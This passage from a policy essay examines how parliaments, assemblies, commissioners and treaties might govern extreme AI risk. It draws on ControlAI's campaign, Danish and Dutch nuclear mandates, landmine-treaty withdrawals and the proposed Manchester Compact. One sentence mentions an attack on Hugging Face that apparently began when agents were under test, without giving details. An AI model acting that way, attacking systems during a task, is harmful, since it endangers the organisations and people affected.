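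Public concern about extreme risk is also high in polls. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. "Concerned" can mean anything from a passing worry to dread, and respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

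Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults in September 2026, found that most wanted to slow it down but also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Doing both would be hard without an agreement with China, and voters disagree about cooperating with other countries. In a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, six in ten Democrats preferred to coordinate with other countries, while six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

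British polls also show public support for regulating AI. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 adults, 87% wanted AI developers to prove their systems safe before release and 60% would outlaw AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, the group behind the British bill to ban superintelligence, paid for the poll and could have chosen favourable questions, so a survey of 3,513 people by two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is better evidence. In that survey, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

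Support this wide would normally attract politicians, but the issue has to compete with rents and hospital waiting times. AI gets attention more easily when it has a local effect. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in early 2026 found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. It is easier for a member to campaign against a data centre that voters can see than against a loss of human control that hasn't happened. The same survey found that people thought politicians had not done enough to rein in AI, according to the Miami Herald.

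### ControlAI's 140 briefings

ControlAI started requesting meetings with legislators in late 2024, without waiting for voters to write, when it had no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. She spoke directly to a legislator in 126 of them and only to staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42% of the sample, peers 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%.

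She asked each of them to sign a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. More than 100 legislators had signed by February 2026, although staff and MPs who saw an early version had told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first ten or so were the hardest to persuade, and once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues.

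ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that by August the campaign had more than 125 supporters in Britain and more than 30 in Canada, and had briefed over 400 legislators in four countries. These figures are the campaign's own. Outsiders can check the signatures, because ControlAI publishes the supporters' names, but they can't check the number of meetings or what anyone said in them.

The statement asks for less than ControlAI does, because it calls for regulation rather than a ban. Its sentence about extinction only reports what others have said, so a member could sign it without sharing their fear. Luciana Berger, a peer and former Labour MP who leads the campaign, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success for her would also include serious investment in British AI. Stan reported that the later letter supporting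 Sobel's bill attracted fewer signatories, just over 70.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others that had sought public support from British politicians or voters, and concluded that ControlAI deserved more funding. The two writers disclosed that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped found and that works with ControlAI. They also disclosed that ControlAI had commented on their draft.

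| Campaign | Aim | Support gathered | Time | Staff working on legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 legislators | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Green principles among Conservatives | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
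| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 MPs | 3 years | No paid staff |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | A pledge on Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Voters' pledges before an election | 223,737 voters | 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK | International development | Over 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
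| The Big Ask | A climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

By this count ControlAI gained about 94 legislators a year. The Big Ask, the campaign for the Climate Change Act, gained 118, although its supporters only had to sign an early day motion. ControlAI also started without the advantages most of the other campaigns had, such as founders who knew politicians or a cause the public already recognised.

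The figure of 94 is generous because it is based on a December 2024 start. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would lower it to 75. It also counts 32 members of the devolved legislatures, who cannot vote at Westminster. Fewer than 50 of the 125 supporters were MPs, whereas the People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year. According to the post, ControlAI's efficiency was 31 legislators per staff member per year. Zero Hour's figure would be between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had two such staff or one, so it is uncertain whether ControlAI was more efficient.

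The post acknowledges that collecting signatures is not the same as passing laws. The Big Ask helped produce a statute, and the People's Pledge helped bring about a referendum. Both had many voters behind them, including some 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, but the post attributes only five to ten of the campaign's supporters to these emails. By May 2026, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and to the kill switch amendment, which eleven MPs co-sponsored.

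### Whose agenda?

The small effect of those emails suggests that ControlAI mostly persuaded legislators itself rather than passing on demands voters were already making. It has also taken part in every later stage. ControlAI says it advises members on legislation, amendments and debates. Its *Campaign Statement* explains that it also invites MPs to introduce its own draft bill, which it had already presented to the prime minister's office. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings in Canada. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and several from like-minded organisations. Members who learn about a risk from one group and then hear its allies as experts may think specialists agree more than they do.

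AI companies see ministers far more often than ControlAI does. In a post, lgonza counted 530 documented ministerial meetings with the industry about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, so the count does not prove undue influence, but it suggests that ministers were hearing mainly one side. ControlAI approached backbenchers, who have few staff and little time for technical papers, with an argument that most of them had not heard.

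Opponents of new rules have also organised, and with more money. According to García Martínez, technology companies and investors planned to spend up to $200 million on the 2026 American elections through two super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. The backers of one, Leading the Future, include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president. It wants a single national framework and says that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China overtake them. Andreessen Horowitz also argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, rather than regulate how models are built, because compliance costs fall hardest on small companies without large legal departments. On the other side, Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

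The point about small companies is good, though legislators could exempt them with a size threshold. The CBS poll showed public support for the argument about China. Punishing harmful uses works when a person commits the harm and can be caught afterwards. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test, before any customer could misuse the agents.

A campaign like ControlAI's widens representation if legislators use it as a starting point and then call witnesses who disagree with it. The Commons business committee partly did this in October.

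### Climate Assembly UK

Citizens' assemblies are meant to show what ordinary people would want if they had time to study a question. An organiser selects members by lottery, experts brief them, and the members discuss the options and vote. In June 2019 six House of Commons select committees commissioned an assembly on how Britain should reach net zero by 2050.

The organisers wrote to 30,000 households chosen at random, and about 1,750 people volunteered. From these a computer picked 110 who matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. It also matched them on how worried they were about climate change, so that enthusiasts would not dominate. The 108 who took part met over six weekends between January and May 2020, the last three online because of the pandemic, and received £150 per weekend.

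After hearing about the subject together, the members split into three groups for topics such as travel and heating, so only about 35 people voted on each of these topics. Among those who considered transport, 86% wanted to end sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by a date between 2030 and 2035, and 80% wanted taxes on flying to rise as people fly more often and further. The group on food wanted people to eat 20% to 40% less meat and dairy, but voluntarily. The members were no greener than average at the start, yet they supported these fairly demanding policies.

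The assembly published its report in September 2020. Two months later the government said it would end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2030, but it had been consulting since February on bringing the date forward, so the assembly may only have made the decision a little easier. On flying, ministers did nearly the opposite of what the members asked, deciding against a frequent flyer tax and halving the duty on domestic flights from 2023. Because select committees had commissioned the assembly, ministers had no duty to follow its advice.

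Ireland gave its assembly a clearer route into parliament. After the members recommended climate policies in 2017, the Irish parliament set up an all-party committee to consider them, and the Dáil endorsed that committee's report in its emergency declaration. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues note in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* that many assemblies lack such a connection. They also describe a continuing dispute over whether a small group can speak for the public when voters did not elect its members and cannot remove them. It is also unclear whether people who have not attended the briefings would accept the conclusions of those who have.

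### Assemblies on AI

During Belgium's rotating presidency of the EU in 2024, its government gathered 60 randomly selected people over three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. In Britain, a charity ran a panel of 11 people alongside the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Both groups discussed AI in general, and no national parliament appears to have convened an assembly on its extreme risks.

Belgium could fairly easily involve citizens in parliamentary work on extreme technological risks. Since 2023–24 its federal parliament has been able to set up committees that mix legislators with citizens drawn by lot. The Brussels regional parliament had already used this method in 2021, when 15 of its members and 45 residents considered 5G mobile networks.

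A citizens' assembly on AI would be harder to run fairly than one on climate. Climate Assembly UK took the net zero target as given, and its experts mostly agreed on the science. Experts on AI disagree about whether the worst risks are real, so the choice of speakers could decide the result. Organisers could let each side choose some of the speakers. Members could then decide how much risk of disaster they would accept for particular benefits.

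### Committees and commissioners for the future

Even a perfect lottery leaves out people who do not exist yet, who can be represented only if someone speaks on their behalf. Children cannot vote, but Littlejohn and Cook reported in *COP26* that legislators widely believed parliaments should listen to children because they will live longest with a changed climate. Lowering the voting age to 16, as Britain plans to do, would give some of them a vote.

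Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future, made up of ordinary legislators, since 1993. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on long-term issues, such as an ageing population, and the committee responds. The committee does not handle bills. Averchenkova and colleagues say it has encouraged debate about long-term effects, but they do not name a law that it changed. Its lack of power may help explain why it has lasted, since ministers have little reason to abolish it.

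In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commissioner for Future Generations, who could demand information and delay bills while preparing an opinion on them. The commissioner's authority covered everything except foreign policy. Shlomo Shoham took the post in 2002 and was its only holder. Members complained about the cost and about his interference in other committees' work, and the Knesset abolished the office after a single term. Hungary's parliament created a commissioner with similar powers in 2007, including the right to go to court. In 2011 a new government with a two-thirds majority reduced the post to a deputy under the general human rights ombudsman.

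Wales has a commissioner with fewer powers. Under a 2015 law, the commissioner can review a public body's decisions, and the body must publish a response that gives reasons for not following any recommendation it rejects. The best-known case is a £1.4 billion plan for 22.5 kilometres of new motorway near Newport. The commissioner argued that the plan was incompatible with the law and that public transport would be a better use of the money. The first minister cancelled the road in 2019 and later called the law instrumental in his decision. He had also given the cost as a reason, so the commissioner was probably one influence among several. Much of the other evidence for the office's success comes from interviews with people closely involved in it.

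By 2026 parliaments had set up 19 bodies of these kinds, and 15 were still active. Argentina and Brazil lost their committees when the majority or a leading sponsor changed. Averchenkova and colleagues see a dilemma in this record, because weak bodies have little influence and strong ones provoke the politicians they obstruct. They suggest requiring ministers to consider a body's advice at set stages and to explain publicly when they reject it. Britain's Climate Change Committee already works much like this, although a government willing to accept the embarrassment can still ignore its advice.

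### Clauses in constitutions

Fewer than ten national constitutions mentioned future generations before the late 1960s, but more than half of all national constitutions did by 2021. Many of these clauses only state a principle. Others set measurable limits, such as Poland's ban on borrowing that would take public debt above three fifths of national income. Bhutan's constitution requires forest to cover at least 60% of the country forever. Forest now covers about 71%, but it already covered more than 60% when Bhutan adopted the clause in 2008, so the requirement has not yet been tested.

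Germany provides the best evidence that a constitutional clause on future generations can change a law. Its constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. In March 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions reduction until after 2030, when governments might have to restrict people's freedom drastically to catch up. Within months parliament raised the 2030 target for cutting emissions from 55% to 65% and moved the date for net zero from 2050 to 2045. The successful complainants were living people, many of them young, and the court said that people not yet born have no enforceable individual rights.

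Most such clauses concern the environment, natural resources or public debt, and a court would struggle to apply them to AI without an agreed measure of the danger. Kenya's constitution has a more adaptable rule, which lets anyone go to court when somebody is likely to violate the right to a healthy environment, without having to show that anyone has been harmed. A similar rule for extreme technological risks would let judges hear a case before a disaster happened, though they would still have to decide which experts to believe.

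### Can people who do not exist instruct a parliament?

Critics of all these arrangements object that a parliament's authority comes from voters who can remove its members, whereas future people can neither choose nor dismiss a commissioner. Future people will also disagree with each other, as people do now, so anyone who claims to speak for them is partly guessing and may be promoting their own opinions. A clause that is nearly impossible to amend also raises the question Thomas Jefferson asked in 1789, whether one generation has the right to bind the next.

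The usual reply is that doing nothing can constrain later generations even more, because they can repeal a bad law but cannot bring back a species or reverse the spread of a runaway pathogen. A representative also does not need to know future people's tastes in detail, since they will certainly need food, clean water and some control over their own affairs. This reply is strongest for extreme risks, because almost any future person would want to avoid a catastrophe that left them no choices.

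A mandate to speak for future generations does not settle what to do about AI. Future people might want the medicines that advanced AI could help to discover, so a commissioner who favoured faster development could invoke them as sincerely as one who favoured a ban. The two would disagree about how likely a disaster is, and their mandate gives neither of them special knowledge of that. This is a good reason to give such commissioners the right to an answer from ministers but no power to block a law.

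Some scholars would give a limited blocking power to elected members instead. If a bill threatened future generations, a third of a chamber could delay it until after the next election or send it to a referendum, so today's voters would still make the final decision. No parliament has tried this. An opposition party might use the power against an ordinary tax bill, since it could easily find an economist to argue that the tax would harm future generations.

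## Treaty mandates, ratification and withdrawal

A commissioner for future generations can question only their own country's government, but an irreversible disaster might start in another country. Countries try to limit such risks with treaties. Governments negotiate these treaties, but parliaments may instruct the negotiators, approve or reject the final text, pass the laws that carry it out and, in some countries, vote on whether to withdraw.

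### Who makes a treaty

Diplomats agree on a treaty's text, and a minister or ambassador signs it. The signature usually shows only that the government intends to join. The treaty binds the state after ratification, the state's formal acceptance of it. Many constitutions require parliament's approval before ratification.

Britain's Parliament has a weak role in treaty-making. Under a 2010 statute, the government must lay most treaties before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. If the Commons votes against ratification, the minister can explain why the treaty should go ahead, which starts another 21 days. The Commons can then vote against it again, so in theory it could block a treaty forever. But the statute guarantees neither a debate nor a vote, and ministers control most of the timetable. Members also have no formal say in the negotiators' instructions.

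The British Parliament has more influence over carrying out a treaty, because a treaty doesn't change British law by itself. Before Britain ratified the cluster munition convention in May 2010, Parliament passed a statute that made it a crime to use, make or possess the weapons. A treaty that obliged AI companies to report incidents would probably need a statute too. The same principle can restrict withdrawal. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not start leaving the EU without a statute, because leaving would remove rights that people held under domestic law. Ministers can generally leave a treaty on their own if doing so doesn't remove such rights.

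Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, is much stronger. The constitution requires its consent to enter any treaty of major importance and to end any treaty it has approved. The government must consult a foreign policy committee before making important decisions. For EU negotiations, ministers present their position to another committee and cannot proceed if parties with a majority of the seats object. Danish governments rarely have a majority of their own, so they have to take these rules seriously.

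The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. Two thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. In the new Senate, a treaty on AI would need at least 11 Republican votes if everyone voted and all 56 Democrats supported it. Presidents avoid this requirement by making most international agreements without a Senate vote. They have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did in 2002 from a treaty limiting missile defences. Congress passed a law in 2023 to stop a president from leaving NATO without congressional approval, but no court has ruled on whether Congress has that power.

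### The Dutch seat at the nuclear ban talks

The Dutch parliament has to approve most treaties, but its best-known intervention on nuclear weapons came before a treaty existed. A peace organisation, the Dutch Red Cross and a bank collected more than 45,000 signatures for a national ban on nuclear weapons, enough to put the subject on the lower house's agenda. After a debate in April 2016, members passed a motion asking the government to work for international negotiations on a ban.

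The Dutch government did not want the kind of ban that its campaigners had in mind. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, which relies on nuclear deterrence, and almost certainly stores American nuclear bombs at the Volkel air base, although ministers do not confirm this. In October 2016 the United States urged its allies to vote against opening negotiations at the UN, and not merely to abstain. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to abstain in the committee vote. The Dutch delegation attended when the talks opened in New York in March 2017, while the American ambassador protested outside the hall with colleagues from other countries that were staying away.

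The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. On 7 July 2017 it cast the only vote against the text, while 122 countries voted in favour and Singapore abstained. The Dutch government said that the treaty conflicted with its NATO obligations, had inadequate rules for verification and could weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The new treaty bars members from allowing nuclear weapons to be stationed on their territory, so joining would have meant removing any US nuclear bombs at Volkel air base.

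The Dutch parliament had made its government attend the negotiations against the wishes of the country's main ally and explain its objections in public, but it did not change Dutch policy on nuclear weapons. The motion concerned starting negotiations and did not oblige ministers to accept the result. A stricter motion might have listed the changes that would make a treaty acceptable, so that MPs could later check whether the delegation had tried to get them. Even then, parliament could not have ratified a treaty the government refused to sign. The Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022 but has not joined the treaty.

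### Denmark's footnotes

The Danish Folketing went further in the 1980s and made its government oppose an alliance policy that ministers supported. In 1979 NATO had decided to place 572 new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own. Poul Schlüter's Conservative-led minority coalition, which took office in September 1982, backed the plan, but the Social Democrats and parties further to the left did not. The small Radical Liberal party held the balance of power, and voted with Schlüter on the economy and with the opposition on nuclear weapons.

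That December the opposition majority suspended Denmark's payments towards the missile bases. Over the next few years it passed more than twenty resolutions on security policy against the government's wishes. It instructed ministers, for example, to argue for delaying the missiles and to work for a Nordic zone free of nuclear weapons. The foreign minister, Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, had to register the resulting reservations at NATO meetings. They appeared as footnotes to the joint statements, and Danes still call this the footnote period.

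Schlüter could have resigned or called an election after any of these defeats. He accepted them because he cared more about his economic programme, and the Radical Liberals did not want to bring him down. This unusual arrangement made the mandates possible. In most parliamentary systems, a government that kept losing votes on its main alliance would not last long.

Denmark dissented and withheld its money, but the missiles still arrived in West Germany, Britain and Italy from late 1983. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remove them in a treaty signed in 1987, and it would be hard to show that Danish footnotes contributed much to this. Critics thought the policy had reduced Denmark's influence in NATO, while supporters thought it had given a voice to the many Europeans who opposed the missiles.

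In April 1988 the parliamentary majority told the government to remind every visiting warship that Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons in its ports. The United States and Britain did not disclose which of their ships carried nuclear weapons, and New Zealand had lost its American security guarantee in a similar dispute two years earlier. Schlüter called an election. Afterwards the Radical Liberals joined his government, which settled on milder wording, and Denmark stopped adding dissenting footnotes to NATO statements.

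A parliament also has to know what its government has agreed to. Denmark had officially refused nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime since the 1950s. In 1995 it became public that in 1957 a prime minister had secretly let the United States keep them in Greenland, then under Danish rule. The Folketing wrote its resolutions on nuclear policy in the 1980s without knowing this.

Both parliaments could direct how their own government used its seat, vote or money, but they could not make an ally change its plans. A mandate on AI would have the same limits, but it could require ministers to take steps that members could check, such as attending talks, proposing a duty to report incidents and publishing their negotiating position.

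### Leaving the weapons treaties

Parliaments have also voted recently to undo bans. Lithuania's parliament, the Seimas, voted 103 to 1 on 18 July 2024 to leave the cluster munition convention. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, after the six months' notice the convention requires. Lithuania said it had never owned cluster munitions, so the vote was about weapons it might want in future. Its government argued that Russia was using them in Ukraine, that they worked well against large attacking forces, and that Lithuania should not deny itself a weapon its enemy had. Estonia, Latvia and Poland had never joined the convention.

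More than 40 governments expressed regret or concern about Lithuania's withdrawal. Campaigners mainly feared that other countries would follow, and within a year five parliaments had voted to leave a different treaty, the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

| Parliament | Date of vote | For | Against | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 16 April 2025 | 66 | 14 | 27 December 2025 |
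| Lithuania | 8 May 2025 | 107 | 0 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 4 June 2025 | 81 | 1 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 19 June 2025 | 157 | 18 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland (lower house) | 25 June 2025 | 413 | 15 | 20 February 2026 |

The combined vote was 824 to 48. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the danger to NATO countries near Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armies needed freedom to choose their weapons. They promised to follow humanitarian law and protect civilians. Finland has the longest border with Russia of the five, about 1,340 kilometres, and used to rely on mines to defend it. It joined the treaty only in 2012 and then destroyed about a million mines.

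The treaty's defenders answered that mines mostly hurt civilians. The *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by researchers linked to the campaign to ban landmines, counted at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2023. Of those whose status was known, 84% were civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long disputed the military value of mines. It also argued that rules for war are pointless if states drop them when war seems likely. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said that weaker commitments would reduce the stigma against mines and make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them again.

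Ukraine's case was different because it was already at war. Under the treaty, a state that gives notice during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. In June 2025, President Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty, and Ukraine then told the UN that it was suspending it for the duration of the war. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

### A ban with rivals outside

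The five parliaments debated withdrawal in public and followed their constitutions, and hardly any members voted against it. These votes complicate the case for giving parliaments a say in withdrawal. Requiring their approval protects a treaty from one leader's change of mind, as the American system does not, but it gives no protection when nearly every political party fears the same neighbour.

A ban on some kinds of AI would face this problem from the start if the United States or China stayed outside. Members would watch what the outsiders built, and one frightening advance could convince several parliaments that the ban put their countries at a disadvantage. A first withdrawal would make the next one easier to defend.

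Rearming after leaving a treaty takes time when the weapons are physical. Finland destroyed a million mines and now has to make or buy new ones. A company that had stopped work on a banned AI model might only need to reopen a file to resume, so an AI treaty would have to slow withdrawal by other means. It could require longer notice, a meeting of all members before any exit takes effect, and the destruction of banned models while the treaty still applies. It could also let a member suspend one specific duty, instead of leaving, if an outsider crossed an agreed line. Allowing suspension might preserve the treaty in a crisis, but it might also give every government an excuse not to comply.

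There is a case for making the first rules modest. In *Technology and International Institutions* (2023), the political scientist Florian Rabitz assesses international responses to new technologies by their scope (how much they cover) and their depth, which includes how precise and binding they are. Rabitz generally assumes that broader and deeper is better, but allows for exceptions. The landmine treaty was deep, with a total ban and fixed deadlines. This worked well for most of its members for more than twenty years, but left those next to Russia no option between full compliance and withdrawal.

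### Parliaments call for international rules on AI

The IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), issued in November 2025 by legislators and parliamentary staff from 65 countries, calls for red lines in its introduction. It does not recommend that parliaments instruct their governments to negotiate them. The closest recommendation encourages parliaments to take part in international discussions on governing AI. The participants had no authority to commit their parliaments to anything.

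Five months later the IPU's committee on democracy and human rights took up the subject in Istanbul. Its motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), calls on parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations and to make sure that international standards reflect their views. It does not repeat the call for red lines or mention a treaty. The motion is more official than the earlier text but weaker, perhaps because the IPU has more than 180 member parliaments and its committee needs wording that nearly all of them can accept.

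In April 2026 the European Parliament's constitutional committee invited members of national parliaments, including those of countries hoping to join the EU, to discuss a possible international convention on AI. Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, a Greek conservative, presented a draft report at the meeting. According to the Parliament's notice of the meeting, *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026), he considered parliamentary involvement essential to the legitimacy of such a process.

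When the full European Parliament debated AI on 22 October, members agreed on little except talking to the United States and China. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member, wanted a "strategic AI restraint treaty" like those on arms control. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with compulsory tests before a system goes on sale. Arba Kokalari, from the Swedish centre-right, accused the Greens and Socialists of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind. She argued that Europe had to lead in building AI to shape the rules.

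On 12 November the chamber adopted its resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times. It called for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies that affect global security and society, and for the EU to take a leading role. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) adds that members did not want safeguards to hamper innovation or competitiveness unnecessarily, which gave Kokalari's side part of what it wanted. Most of the resolution concerns other matters, such as election law and the use of AI inside EU institutions.

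The resolution is not binding. In EU treaty-making, national governments authorise the negotiations and the Commission usually conducts them. The European Parliament's power lies mainly at the end of the process, because most important agreements need its consent. In 2012 it rejected an international agreement against counterfeiting by 478 votes to 39, and the agreement never took effect. Parliament could therefore refuse an AI treaty that it thought too weak, but it cannot start negotiations on a stronger one.

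Members also explained too little about the nuclear model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, in exchange for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other parties agreed not to build any, accepted inspections and got help with civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country has joined, and far fewer have the bomb than many experts once predicted. But India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb three years later.

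The same bargain for AI might let the United States and China keep their most capable systems, subject to inspection, while every other country agreed not to build any. Many of the legislators in Kuala Lumpur would presumably oppose this, since they demanded an equal voice for poorer countries and rejected "the concentration of power in the hands of a few actors". A treaty could instead apply the same limits to every country, but it would then resemble the nuclear ban, which the Dutch voted against and no nuclear power has joined.

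Inspectors would find large data centres easier to detect than finished models. The data centres are about as hard to hide as uranium enrichment plants, and their owners buy specialised chips from a few suppliers, but a finished model fits on storage devices that a person can carry.

The great powers have resisted much smaller steps. In November 2025, a UN General Assembly committee approved two resolutions asking for more scrutiny of military AI, including its use with nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States opposed them, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The two governments have since diverged on AI diplomacy, and in September 2026 the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue with China. No parliament had asked for that dialogue, but it may matter more than the resolutions.

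### The Manchester Compact

The Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham proposed to MPs on 30 November 2026, depends on the G20, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. Burnham hopes G20 leaders will agree on the compact at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

The government's announcement lists four guardrails (10 Downing Street):

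- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

Burnham told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the laboratories. The announcement does not mention this. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards may matter more than the guardrails, because "step in" could mean anything from issuing a warning to cutting the power.

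The first guardrail is also a promise that nobody yet knows how to keep. In its letter to Burnham, the institute wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Read strictly, the guardrail would therefore forbid companies to build such systems until the techniques improve. Burnham has not said that he reads it that way.

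Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, welcomed the principles and asked whether the laboratories would go along with them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. In the transcript Byrne (2026) posted as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister answered that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some people there wanted governments to intervene. His answer did not settle who would decide what an evaluator may publish.

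The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement there would reach nearly all the leading AI developers. But it works by consensus, and President Trump has dismissed the need for guardrails. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of winning the race against China. Burnham conceded that the world could not wait until the summit to act. AI companies will probably release several more generations of models before then.

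The announcement gives parliaments no role. The word "compact" leaves open whether he wants a treaty or a political statement, and G20 leaders normally issue statements. If the compact is a statement, the British government would not have to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and Trump would not need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Governments adopted the declaration of the 2023 AI Safety Summit without these steps. Skipping them makes agreement easier, but it also lets any later leader ignore the compact without anyone's approval.

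The business committee has asked ministers to publish their objectives for international AI talks by about mid-February, nine months before the summit. If they do, the Commons could debate and vote on them, which would be the closest thing Britain has to a Danish mandate. Members could ask for a duty to report incidents within a set number of hours, or for a right for evaluators to publish without the company's permission. Legislators in the other G20 countries could put the same demands to their own leaders.

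Britain will also need a statute, because a statement by G20 leaders cannot force a company to admit an inspector or report an accident. The AI bill the committee wants would impose both duties on companies operating in Britain. If Parliament passed it before the November 2027 summit, Burnham could show other leaders rules already in force, rather than ask them to promise something his own country has not done.

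## Why parliaments hold back

The British government agreed in January 2025 that the country needed AI legislation, but almost two years later it had still not introduced a bill. *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of AI* (Bar Siman Tov, 2025) describes dramatic recent growth in the attention parliaments pay to AI. Some have good reason to pass few AI laws, because the EU's AI Act already covers their countries and, as the IPU notes, reduces the need for national laws. But for several reasons, attention to AI has rarely led to laws on its worst risks, in the EU or elsewhere.

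### Ministers control the timetable

Under Standing Order 14 of the House of Commons, a rule dating from 1902, "government business shall have precedence at every sitting", with some exceptions. According to the BBC's *Should the House of Commons take back control of the agenda?*, the Commons has less control over its own work than the Scottish Parliament and far less than the US Congress. Ministers decide what the House votes on, so they could keep a bill on AI from reaching a vote even if most members supported it.

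Other parliaments set their agendas differently. In Scotland, a bureau of party representatives proposes the programme and all members vote on it. *The House Rules?* (Russell and Paun, 2007) drew on Scotland, Germany, New Zealand and Australia for ideas to give the Commons more autonomy. *Taking Back Control* (Russell and Gover) later argued that a majority of MPs should govern the House's time, and could do so by voting to approve or change the agenda.

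MPs have taken control of the agenda from the government a few times. Grew's *The Cooper amendment*, written at the time, describes Yvette Cooper and Nick Boles's attempt in January 2019 to set aside Standing Order 14 for a private member's bill against leaving the EU without a deal. They lost, but a similar attempt succeeded that March, and on 3 April the Commons passed Cooper's bill in one day, by 313 votes to 312. The government had no majority of its own, its party had split, and the country was days from a legal deadline, advantages that members worried about AI do not have.

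Permanent reforms have been more modest. According to the Hansard Society's *Opening up the usual channels*, MPs began electing the chairs of select committees after a committee chaired by Tony Wright reported in 2009, and a new Backbench Business Committee took over part of the timetable. Backbenchers can use that time for debates but usually not to pass bills. The Wright committee also wanted a body to share control of the government's time, but no government has set one up.

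Government control of the timetable cannot fully explain why parliaments hold back. The kill switch amendment had debating time because it was attached to a government bill, but ministers still refused it. The US Congress runs its own agenda and has passed no general law on frontier AI. Loosening government control of the timetable would mostly help proposals that have majority support but cannot get a vote, and nobody knows whether any strict AI bill has that support.

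### Rewards for relief

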